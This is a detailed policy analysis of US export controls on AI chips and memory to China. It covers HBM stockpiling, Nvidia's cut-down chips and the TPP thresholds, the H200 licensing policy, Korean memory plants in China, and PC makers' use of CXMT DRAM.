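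The 20 per cent figure is uncertain. In *US tightened chip controls put Samsung's China operations at risk*, Tsai attributes the same number to analysts, but Patel told Schneider it was about 30 per cent. Chiang and Chen report in *South Korea downplays the impact of US' HBM export control* that South Korea's trade ministry called China a small portion of Samsung's HBM business. The ministry was trying to reassure investors, and it gave no number that would settle the matter.

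The same pattern appears on a larger scale in tool sales, though analysts interpret it differently. Patel told Schneider that China's share of the big toolmakers' sales rose from around 30 per cent to the high forties after October 2022, peaking at 49 per cent at some companies. Greg Allen of CSIS, in the same discussion, attributed the rise to buying ahead. Allen said that the 49 per cent quarter covered machines meant for 2025 to 2027, and that the Dutch lithography firm ASML had reported that Chinese customers could barely install equipment as fast as it arrived. Allen expected sales to fall within a year or two. Patel doubted this, arguing that Chinese purchases followed strategic priorities and had stayed high for longer than expected after earlier rounds of controls.

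Nine months after the rule, SemiAnalysis reported that many key suppliers still earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China. This supports Patel's view, at least for tools that remained legal to sell. But revenue is weak evidence, because a supplier earns the same from a tool whether the buyer hoards it or installs it in a new factory. Counts of machines still in their crates would help distinguish hoarding from factory building, and the toolmakers' service engineers are best placed to provide them.

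Sales that surge before a control takes effect and collapse afterwards suggest lawful stockpiling. In early 2025, by contrast, the revenue of Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China surged after the ban had begun, which pointed SemiAnalysis towards the removable stacks. But sales data come too late to help with a rule that has a 29-day gap, because December's figures appear only after December is over.

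### Short notice or consultation

Seven million stacks would supply 875,000 910Cs before losses, more than all the Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. If the estimate is roughly right, buyers stockpiled that much memory in the last month before the control took effect. AI Frontiers concludes that BIS should issue future controls with as little warning as possible, even if allies have not fully agreed. CSIS similarly complains that Washington and its allies update controls about once a year, while Chinese companies make large bets within weeks. Huawei also stockpiled a multiyear supply of American chips before the 2020 restrictions.

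The case for consulting allies is that if foreign suppliers can still sell to China, a US control may only move the sale to them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, argued in December 2024, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that Washington had to work with other governments because Chinese buyers could otherwise turn to suppliers in Japan, Korea or Europe. Allen told Schneider that the process took a long time because it meant negotiating with several US agencies, American industry and allied governments at once, which produced more than 200 pages that everyone could accept. Schneider replied that the allies' consent was legally unnecessary because the Foreign Direct Product Rule already reached their companies, and that fines in the billions would make them comply. Schneider thought the administration simply preferred cooperation.

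Allen's argument is stronger for chipmaking tools. When the Japanese and Dutch governments have been slower to impose controls, their firms have repeatedly made the sales that American firms could not, so a sudden American rule could send the rush orders to them. BIS could override those governments, but it would then have to enforce its rules on their companies without their help.

The argument is much weaker for memory. According to Bloomberg, Micron had already stopped selling HBM to China after Beijing banned its chips from critical infrastructure in 2023, which left Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS reached both through the Foreign Direct Product Rule without any matching Korean control, and Bloomberg was already describing the planned restriction as unilateral in July. BIS seems to have delayed the HBM control mostly because it was part of a package with two dozen new types of controlled tools,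 140 Entity List additions and exemptions for allies. It could have issued the HBM control separately in August. Buyers would still have rushed to stockpile, but they would have had less time, and Samsung would have had fewer finished stacks to sell.

The US government could also have acted faster by sending orders to two memory makers, as it did with TSMC. In early November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China, two months before it published a general rule on the subject.

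Patel's point about inventory is the best defence of the month's delay. When BIS restricted Nvidia's accelerators, Nvidia could sell them to other buyers who were short of chips. Samsung had struggled to qualify its memory with the big American customers, and its stock of HBM2E had few buyers outside China. An immediate ban would have left a company in an allied country with stock it could not sell. But at AI Frontiers' valuation that stock was worth somewhat more than $1 billion, and the cost of compensating Samsung would have been small compared with the harm of letting Huawei have the memory.

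Companies need some time to update their paperwork and customer checks. But BIS expected the entire December rule to generate only 75 additional licence applications a year, and few of the firms affected by its HBM provisions could have been surprised by them. It would be more workable to stop sales to China on the day of the announcement and give companies a month or two to prepare the paperwork for sales elsewhere.

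Even complete secrecy would not have stopped all the buying. CXMT started buying in response to outside commentary alone, and Chinese firms had been largely free to buy HBM for 26 months after the first controls on accelerators.

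## Designing a weaker product for the Chinese market

The limit on HBM left memory makers with almost none they could sell to China. Accelerator designers had more room to adapt their products, and since 2022 Nvidia and AMD have repeatedly modified their chips to stay under the limits on processors.

A new processor takes years to design, and an export limit may not last that long. So the designer usually takes an existing chip and permanently restricts the features the rule covers, leaving everything else as fast as possible. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that computed above a certain speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600, so Nvidia cut that to 400 and sold the result as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Neither the A800 nor the H800 lost any of the computing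 speed that matters for AI.

Slow links between chips make it harder to train one model across thousands of them, but engineers can partly work around this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip performs with how long the numbers are:

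TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so an exporter can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the operations per second on the datasheet by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same TPP at both lengths. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

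Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The regulations disregard such skipping, and without it the H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989.5 by the 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with newer memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368.

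A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled. To stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones, BIS also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 escapes control only if its density is below 1.6. For a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the density must be below 3.2. The H20's TPP is just under 2,400. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, which gives the H20 a density of 2.9. A die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the limit. Each H20 therefore uses as much processor silicon as an H100 but has about 15 per cent of its computing performance.

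| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 400 | Permitted until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 | Permitted until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| RTX 5090D | about 4,750 | 1,792 | none | Over the memory limit of April 2025 |
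| RTX 5090D V2 | about 4,750 | 1,344 | none | Under that limit |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

### The H20's fast memory

The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth. Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second. The H100 has less memory, and the H20's is about a fifth faster.

The H20's faster memory matters for running models, because memory speed largely determines how fast they generate text. With a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights for each token and an H20 needs 17.5. For a single user, the H20 therefore generates 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100.

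The H20 writes answers faster than the H100 but starts them later because it takes longer to process the prompt. A model can process all the words of a prompt together, which takes a lot of computing and little memory traffic. At roughly two operations per weight per token, a 2,000-token prompt requires 280 trillion operations on a model with 70 billion weights. At peak speed, that takes 0.14 seconds on the H100 and nearly a second on the H20.

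The H20 also runs out of computing power sooner when it serves many people at once. By the same arithmetic, computing power becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous conversations on an H20, compared with almost 300 on an H100. In practice, the H100 would not get near 300 with this model, because it has only 10 gigabytes left for the records of the conversations. The H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in training, which is mostly computing.

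Before April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing capacity to about 220,000 H100s. Each H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's capacity, so that is nearly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 apiece, which fits the prices reported at the time. In memory speed, the same chips equal about 1.75 million H100s. Computing capacity is the better guide to what China could train with them, and memory speed to how much text they could generate.

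### Stranded stock

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. The government wrote to companies directly instead of publishing a rule, so the memory threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second became known through press reports.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations, which cut its adjusted gross margin from 71.3 to 61.0 per cent, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company said that the H20 had no market outside China and that the US government had allowed no grace period to sell the remaining stock.

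The charge was about four times the value of the HBM that Samsung would have been left holding if the December 2024 control had also taken effect immediately. Much of the exposure came from orders already placed with suppliers, so a company designing for one restricted market has to count those orders as part of its risk, along with its finished chips.

AMD had the same experience on a smaller scale. In 2024 the US government judged AMD's first cut-down accelerator for China, the MI309, still too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD then weakened the design further to make the MI308. The April 2025 licence requirement also covered the MI308, and AMD estimated that this would cost it up to $800 million.

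### Gaming and workstation cards

The regulations are more lenient towards chips that the maker does not design or market for data centres. These chips are exempt from the density limits and are controlled only from a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 5090D, with a TPP of about 4,750. Its memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second was over the April 2025 threshold. The replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, has a quarter less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, just under the threshold.

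This category depends on how the maker markets a card, but buyers may use the card for something else. Workshops in China have removed the processors and memory from gaming cards and remounted them on boards that fit into servers, sometimes with twice the original memory. A seller can check its distributors but is unlikely to be able to track individual cards through the retail market.

Large companies now openly order such cards for AI. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report, describes orders from the three Chinese companies for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 each. According to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, the companies want the card mainly for inference, which is running models they have already trained. If the cards are delivered,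 the companies will be using processors that Nvidia designed for professional workstations to do data-centre work, apparently within the rules.

Most of the cards Chinese buyers have ordered will not arrive soon. The orders total more than 6 million, while Nvidia can reportedly make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. One source told Reuters that buyers might get 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* puts the share at 1 per cent. The permitted card competes for factory capacity with Rubin, Nvidia's next data-centre platform, which will probably get priority.

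Demand for a weakened product also depends on what buyers expect to be allowed to buy later. In 2025 Chinese firms showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a similar card, because they hoped Washington would permit something better. Stan says they changed their minds because that hope faded and computing capacity was short.

### The decision to allow the H200

On paper, the US government did allow more capable chips to be sold to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent cut to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January.

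The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This time BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit existing chips, since the MI325X, at about 20,900, is less than half a per cent below it. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. The policy applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company cannot use it to sell a new chip designed for China. Stocking H200s is also less risky than stocking H20s, because customers outside China can use the H200.

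An applicant must show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from more advanced chips for American users. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The application must list remote users in China and seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export, but may test only a sample from each batch.

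The policy covers only exports from the United States. A shipment directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, as does a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in another country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips travel to America first, and the government collects its 25 per cent there as an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips take this route.

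### China's response

In January David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but Beijing was holding back imports. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

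Beijing did let in some H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly told firms they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per company, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

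That restriction may help explain why chips accumulated in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of the restricted market, so the chips had already arrived under those rules, but Beijing did not yet consider them to have entered China.

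On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter, which runs past December, includes no sales of these chips to China.

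The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Together they imply a price of $4,000 per chip, about a third of the price of the much weaker RTX PRO 5500. At a more realistic $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would be the revenue from 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the estimate of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

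Legal supply should have lowered smugglers' prices, but so little reached the mainland that prices rose. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Worldwide demand for computing probably accounts for part of the rise.

### Whether the sales slow Chinese rivals

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that American companies should compete in China. In April he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Kessler similarly defended the H200 decision, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that it would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that each Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei and other Chinese designers,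 and keeps Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's chips. Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, and Chinese designers have taken over much of that market.

Opponents reply that the sales give Chinese laboratories computing power they would otherwise lack. The argument about revenue requires imported chips to replace Chinese ones, as they would if Chinese makers had unsold stock. But shortages of memory and factory capacity limit those makers' output, and buyers who order 6 million workstation cards with little prospect of getting them are evidently not choosing between suppliers. For now, an H200 sold to China mostly adds to what Huawei can supply.

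The argument about software is harder to dismiss, because engineers' habits matter even when Huawei sells every chip it makes. But Beijing weakens that argument by steering inference towards Chinese processors and rationing American ones. Huawei keeps a protected market whether or not Washington allows American sales. If Chinese memory production grows enough that Huawei has unsold chips, American sales could start to reduce its revenue, but Beijing would then have even less reason to allow them.

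## Dividing factories and sales between markets

Nvidia owns no chip plants, so it could only change the product it sold to China. Samsung and SK Hynix also have factories to divide, and both make ordinary memory in China while keeping HBM and their newest processes in South Korea. Micron packages chips in Xi'an but makes no wafers in China, though a Chinese ban has forced it to divide its customers.

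### What the Korean companies make in China

Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Dalian make NAND flash, which keeps data without power and is used for storage in phones and data centres. Manufacturers build NAND cells in layers, and more layers hold more data in the same area. SK Hynix's plants in Wuxi, near Shanghai, make DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. The industry labels recent DRAM generations 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest.

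| Plant | Product | Process in China, late 2026 | Newest process in Korea | Share of company's output of that product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 236 layers, moving to 286 | 286 layers, about 400 planned | 30 to 40 per cent |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | mostly 1a | 1c | 30 to 40 per cent |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 192 layers, moving to 240 | 321 layers | 35 to 45 per cent |

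The shares are estimates, mostly from the research firm TrendForce. Its *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) put Xi'an at 30 to 35 per cent of Samsung's NAND output in 2025. Reuters' sources later put it at about 40 per cent. *SK hynix’s Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026), also from TrendForce, forecasts that China will hold 30 to 35 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM capacity and 35 to 40 per cent of its NAND capacity in 2026, about five percentage points below TrendForce's output estimates for 2025.

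SK Hynix's spending is a better guide than its current output to where it wants to grow. It invested about 1 trillion won in Wuxi and Dalian in 2025, according to TrendForce. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing, reports total spending of 27.5 trillion won on plant and equipment that year. Its Chinese plants therefore received less than 4 per cent of the money, although they made more than a third of its memory. The company is putting new HBM capacity into Cheongju, in Korea, and building a packaging plant in Indiana.

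### From standing authorisation to yearly licences

The October 2022 controls covered equipment for plants making NAND with 128 or more layers or DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer. The Korean plants in China met that description, so their suppliers needed American permission to keep shipping tools. BIS first gave SK Hynix a one-year exemption. The company told investors in October 2022 that without an extension it would need a separate licence for each piece of equipment (Moon, *SK Hynix "If next year's China export control license is not extended*).

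In October 2023 BIS made SK Hynix a validated end user, which lets suppliers ship approved kinds of equipment to named plants without individual licences. Samsung received the same status. Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports* gives several reasons for these decisions. Limits on upgrades would have helped the firms' Chinese competitors, Seoul argued that China already had the fairly basic technology these plants used, and Washington wanted to reward the two companies for investing in the United States.

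On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would end the status on 31 December, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". Oxford Analytica considers the label misleading because the previous administration had deliberately designed the policy and consulted allies about it. TSMC lost the same status for its Nanjing plant a few days later, according to Fortune (2025).

A yearly licence replaced the old arrangement. Each company now submits a plan of the American equipment it will need, and BIS approves shipments for the year within quantity limits. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that both Korean companies got their 2026 licences in December 2025, just as the old arrangement was ending. These licences cover all three plants.

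According to the SK hynix prospectus, some equipment takes more than a year to arrive when demand is high. A machine ordered at the start of a one-year licence could therefore arrive after the licence had expired, and the company would need a new licence to receive it.

### Upgrades under a policy against upgrades

When BIS ended the standing authorisation, it said it would license equipment to keep the existing plants running but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. The plants have upgraded anyway. Samsung finished converting Xi'an from 128 to 236 layers on 30 March 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the next stage is 286 layers, with output of 5,000 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. SK Hynix has approval to make NAND of up to 240 layers in Dalian.

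Both companies confirmed the upgrades and said they were consulting Washington closely. Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment the US government had licensed. Samsung said it was not expanding capacity, which may be true if it counts wafers. But if the cells stay the same size, a wafer with 236 layers stores about 1.8 times as much data as one with 128, so a plant could ship much more memory without exceeding a limit on wafers.

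Some of the equipment may have arrived before the rules changed, as uncertainty about licences gives companies a reason to install it early. SK Hynix's equipment investment in its Chinese plants rose tenfold in 2025, according to a Korean newspaper report summarised by TrendForce, and about 90 per cent of the transactions involved Wuxi. The company sent machines from its Korean plants to China and moved ageing ones back, reportedly within the limits of US rules. Strong demand for memory would also explain the increase. But *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks grow* (Wang, 2026) describes both companies spending more on their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 even as their future access to Western tools becomes less predictable.

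Washington has been firmer about expansion. SK Hynix wanted to fill empty cleanroom space in Dalian with American equipment. The revenue would help pay for two NAND plants that its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to build in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion. Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS maintained that the United States did not want to send China more tools for upgrades or expansion, but the department never formally refused the licence.

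On 4 December 2026 sources told Reuters that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, and the state governor's office confirmed it. The additional licences had still not been granted, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One source also blamed a weaker NAND market, so the licence dispute may not have been decisive. In early November the company was separately negotiating a 2027 licence for the equipment it needs to keep Dalian running.

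SK Hynix's Dalian plant is also subject to other authorities' rules. The company could not have bought the extra tools unless the US Treasury waived its restrictions on American investment in China. Companies that take federal chip subsidies, as SK Hynix may for its Indiana plant, cannot materially expand in China for ten years. When China's competition regulator approved SK Hynix's purchase of the Dalian plant from Intel, it required the company to maintain a reasonable level of production for five years from December 2021. If the US government had cut off equipment and spare parts during that period, SK Hynix could have had trouble meeting that requirement.

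### Sending Wuxi's wafers to Korea

SK Hynix has split the manufacture of a single chip between two countries because extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines may not go to China. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. EUV machines use light of a very short wavelength, so they can print in one exposure what older machines need several to do. ASML is the only company that makes them. SK Hynix had planned to install them in Wuxi, but American officials objected in 2021, according to Kim and Cho's *US-China Conflict Hits SK Hynix's China Investment Hard*.

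SK Hynix's 1a DRAM uses EUV, so for production in Wuxi the company does the EUV steps in Korea and the rest in China, according to a January 2026 report in the Korean newspaper ETNews, which SemiWiki (2026) reproduces in translation. About 90 per cent of Wuxi's capacity of 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month had switched to 1a by then. ETNews attributes its account to the industry, not to a named company official. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) gives the same figures, though it may have drawn on the same report.

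The arrangement is technically plausible because few layers need EUV. TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*, an analysis of a finished chip, found that SK Hynix had used EUV for two layers. The Wuxi plant would process a wafer up to the first EUV layer, send it to Korea, and continue when it returned. The light-sensitive coating deteriorates if a wafer waits too long, so the Korean plant probably applies and exposes the coating, develops the pattern, and etches that pattern into the wafer before sending it back. ETNews does not specify whether each wafer travels twice or stays in Korea for the steps between the two EUV layers.

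This route complies with the ban because no EUV machine enters China. It also lets Korea stop most of Wuxi's output, since the plant cannot finish its 1a wafers without the Korean steps. China could do the same by holding up the wafers at customs.

As with SMIC's two joined plants, the Wuxi plant's location does not show where its wafers get their most advanced processing. In Wuxi's case, that step takes place outside China, and an audit of the plant's equipment would find nothing capable of printing the finest layers of the chips it ships.

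### What the division costs

The clearest drawback of the Wuxi arrangement is that it uses EUV capacity in Korea. If every 1a wafer needs two exposures, the Korean plants carry out about 330,000 exposures a month for Wuxi. At an average of 100 wafers an hour, including stoppages, that would occupy four or five EUV machines, each costing well over $100 million. SK Hynix could otherwise use them for newer DRAM, including the dies in HBM. The arrangement also adds freight costs and makes each wafer take longer to produce.

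Large buyers generally test and approve memory from a particular plant and process before using it. SK Hynix therefore cannot simply replace output from its Wuxi plant with chips from Korea if a licence lapses, even where the two are meant to be identical. The safest course is to get approval for both plants in advance, though this means testing the same product twice.

Older technology makes each wafer less valuable. By layer count alone, a 321-layer wafer from Korea holds about two-thirds more data than a 192-layer wafer from Dalian. I-Connect007's *SK Hynix to Expand Wuxi Fab Legacy Production Capacity* reports that SK Hynix had planned to move the Wuxi plant's main production to 1z, but in 2023 the American limits led it to expand older 21-nanometre lines instead. It also started about 30 per cent fewer wafers there, partly because demand was weak. The conversion to 1a reversed the shift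 to older technology.

Chinese competitors have gained from the uncertainty. The share of China's NAND market held by Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 38.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia quoted by 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026). Samsung's share fell from 36 to 33.5 per cent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17. YMTC mainly makes 160- and 232-layer chips and already makes small quantities with 294 layers. Holding SK Hynix's Dalian factory at 240 layers therefore withholds little NAND technology that YMTC lacks, and it makes SK Hynix less competitive in China.

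The case for limiting DRAM is stronger. CXMT has no EUV machines, and SK Hynix keeps its 1b and 1c processes in Korea. But not every advanced generation requires EUV. Micron made 1a and 1b chips without it by exposing the same layer several times with older machines. A Chinese company could do the same if it accepted more steps and more defects. Wuxi also already makes 1a DRAM, which is good enough for fairly recent HBM, since Samsung built its HBM3E from 1a dies. SK Hynix's separation of HBM from ordinary DRAM therefore depends heavily on keeping the equipment and expertise for stacking in Korea.

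### Dividing the customers

SK Hynix's Chinese sales subsidiaries brought in 12.8 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, which was 24 per cent of the company's revenue and almost five times as much as a year earlier. The company's worldwide revenue tripled over the same period. Chinese customers can still buy ordinary DRAM and NAND, including chips from Korea.

According to its prospectus, SK hynix stopped selling to Huawei and its listed affiliates in September 2020, and its sales subsidiaries have greatly reduced their reliance on distributors. If so, Huawei got the SK hynix HBM in its stockpile through another buyer.

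In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron had failed a security review and barred operators of critical information infrastructure from buying its products. The SK hynix prospectus describes the ban as a response to American measures. The ban did not cover all Chinese companies, but it made Micron a risky supplier for data centres, many of which serve government or other sensitive customers.

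In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server memory to data centres in China because that business had not recovered. It would keep supplying Chinese makers of cars and phones, as well as two Chinese customers with large data-centre operations abroad, one of them Lenovo. Micron's total sales in mainland China were $3.4 billion, or 12 per cent of its revenue, in its previous financial year.

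For these two customers, Micron divides its sales by where the memory will operate. The American HBM rules also depend on the buyer's parent company, so Micron would need a licence to sell HBM to the same sites abroad. If some of the server memory later moved to mainland China, the buyer might breach the Chinese ban, but the American limit on HBM would be unaffected.

Micron also kept its packaging plant in Xi'an. A month after the ban, it announced that it would invest another 4.3 billion yuan there, about $600 million at the time. Packaging exposes less of a memory maker's technology than making wafers does, and a local plant helps Micron serve the phone and car makers that still buy from it.

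### Know-how that leaves with people

Engineers in Wuxi still learn the rest of the 1a process if the plant has no EUV. Making a chip takes several hundred steps, and they need to know nearly all of them to run the plant. They also learn how to find the causes of defects. SK Hynix had 11,333 employees in China in March 2026, almost a quarter of its workforce, and some of them will eventually work for its competitors. Much of what they take with them is ordinary professional skill, which export controls cannot recover.

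The best-documented leaks to CXMT, however, came from the Korean side. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung department head, surnamed Kim, to seven years in prison for leaking 18-nanometre DRAM technology to the Chinese company. A former employee of an equipment supplier, surnamed Bang, received two and a half years in the same case. Supplier staff are a weak point because they work with several memory makers and can learn how each one sets up its machines.

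Prosecutors brought a larger case in December 2025, indicting ten people, including a former Samsung executive, over a newer ten-nanometre-class DRAM process. They alleged that a researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before joining CXMT, and that the information helped CXMT begin producing such chips in 2023. If the allegations are true, neither software that blocks file transfers nor tighter limits on equipment for Wuxi would have stopped the leak.

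A process recipe can save years of failed experiments, although CXMT still needed its own equipment and had to make the steps work on it. Samsung had kept the newer process in Korea, but that did not stop CXMT from hiring people who knew it. The main protections against this kind of leak are employment contracts, internal monitoring and Korea's law on national core technology, which the courts generally apply after the information has left.

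A sale could also transfer expertise lawfully. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that SK Hynix was considering selling a stake in its packaging plant in Chongqing, and that possible buyers included Chinese investment funds and chip companies. SK Hynix said it had not made a decision. The plant employs about 3,000 people and was built mainly to serve the NAND market, so a sale would not include an HBM line. But it would give the buyer a working plant and a workforce trained in packaging, which is increasingly important for HBM.

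## Keeping Chinese memory out of products for the United States

Since mid-2026 HP, Asus and Acer have used Chinese memory in some notebooks but kept it out of those they sell in the United States. TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* summarises a Nikkei Asia report that the three companies put small amounts of ordinary DRAM from CXMT into a handful of models for other countries. *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory* (Wang, 2026) adds that these are budget models.

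PC makers spend months checking the signals, heat and behaviour of a new supplier's chips on each platform before using them. HP and Dell were reportedly testing CXMT's memory by early February. 김 (2026), in *HP·ASUS, 노트북에 창신메모리 쓴다…"반도체 너무 부족해*, dates the end of testing at HP, Asus and Acer to around the middle of the year. Nikkei did not name Dell among the companies using the chips.

### The shortage

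The PC makers turned to CXMT because the AI boom had left them short of memory. In a July letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, attributes the shortage to the three big memory makers moving production from consumer memory to HBM. HBM stores less data on the same area of silicon, so each wafer switched to it also reduces the total memory supply.

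Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) reports that data centres will take about 70 per cent of all memory chips made in 2026 and that DRAM costs tripled in 18 months. TechRadar reports a rise of 400 per cent or more in a year, but that is for the spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery. Large manufacturers buy mostly on contracts, whose prices move more slowly. Some PC makers are putting outdated parts into new machines, and the research firm IDC expects the PC market to shrink by more than 11 per cent this year.

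Nikkei's sources said CXMT's DRAM cost no less than Samsung's and that buyers could not book it beyond the current quarter. HP, Asus and Acer mainly want the option of a fourth supplier. A supply chain manager who works with HP and Asus told Nikkei that the companies did not want to neglect a potentially important source while the market was so tight.

### Why the volumes are small

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron hold more than 90 per cent of the market, and they decide who gets chips when supply is short. An executive at one PC company told Nikkei, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment." TechRadar reports a fear of losing supply from the three companies, but no actual threat by any of them.

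A PC maker's fear of retaliation by its usual memory suppliers is reasonable even if retaliation is unlikely. Suppose the maker receives 97 units from those suppliers and buys another 3 from CXMT. If the usual suppliers cut deliveries by a tenth, the maker would lose 9.7 units. Even a one-in-three chance of that cut would make the expected loss larger than the 3 units gained.

This explains why the companies buy so little, but not why they keep the chips out of American models, since Samsung presumably minds losing a sale in Germany as much as one in Ohio. The geographical split makes more sense as a response to American law and politics.

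### What American law restricts

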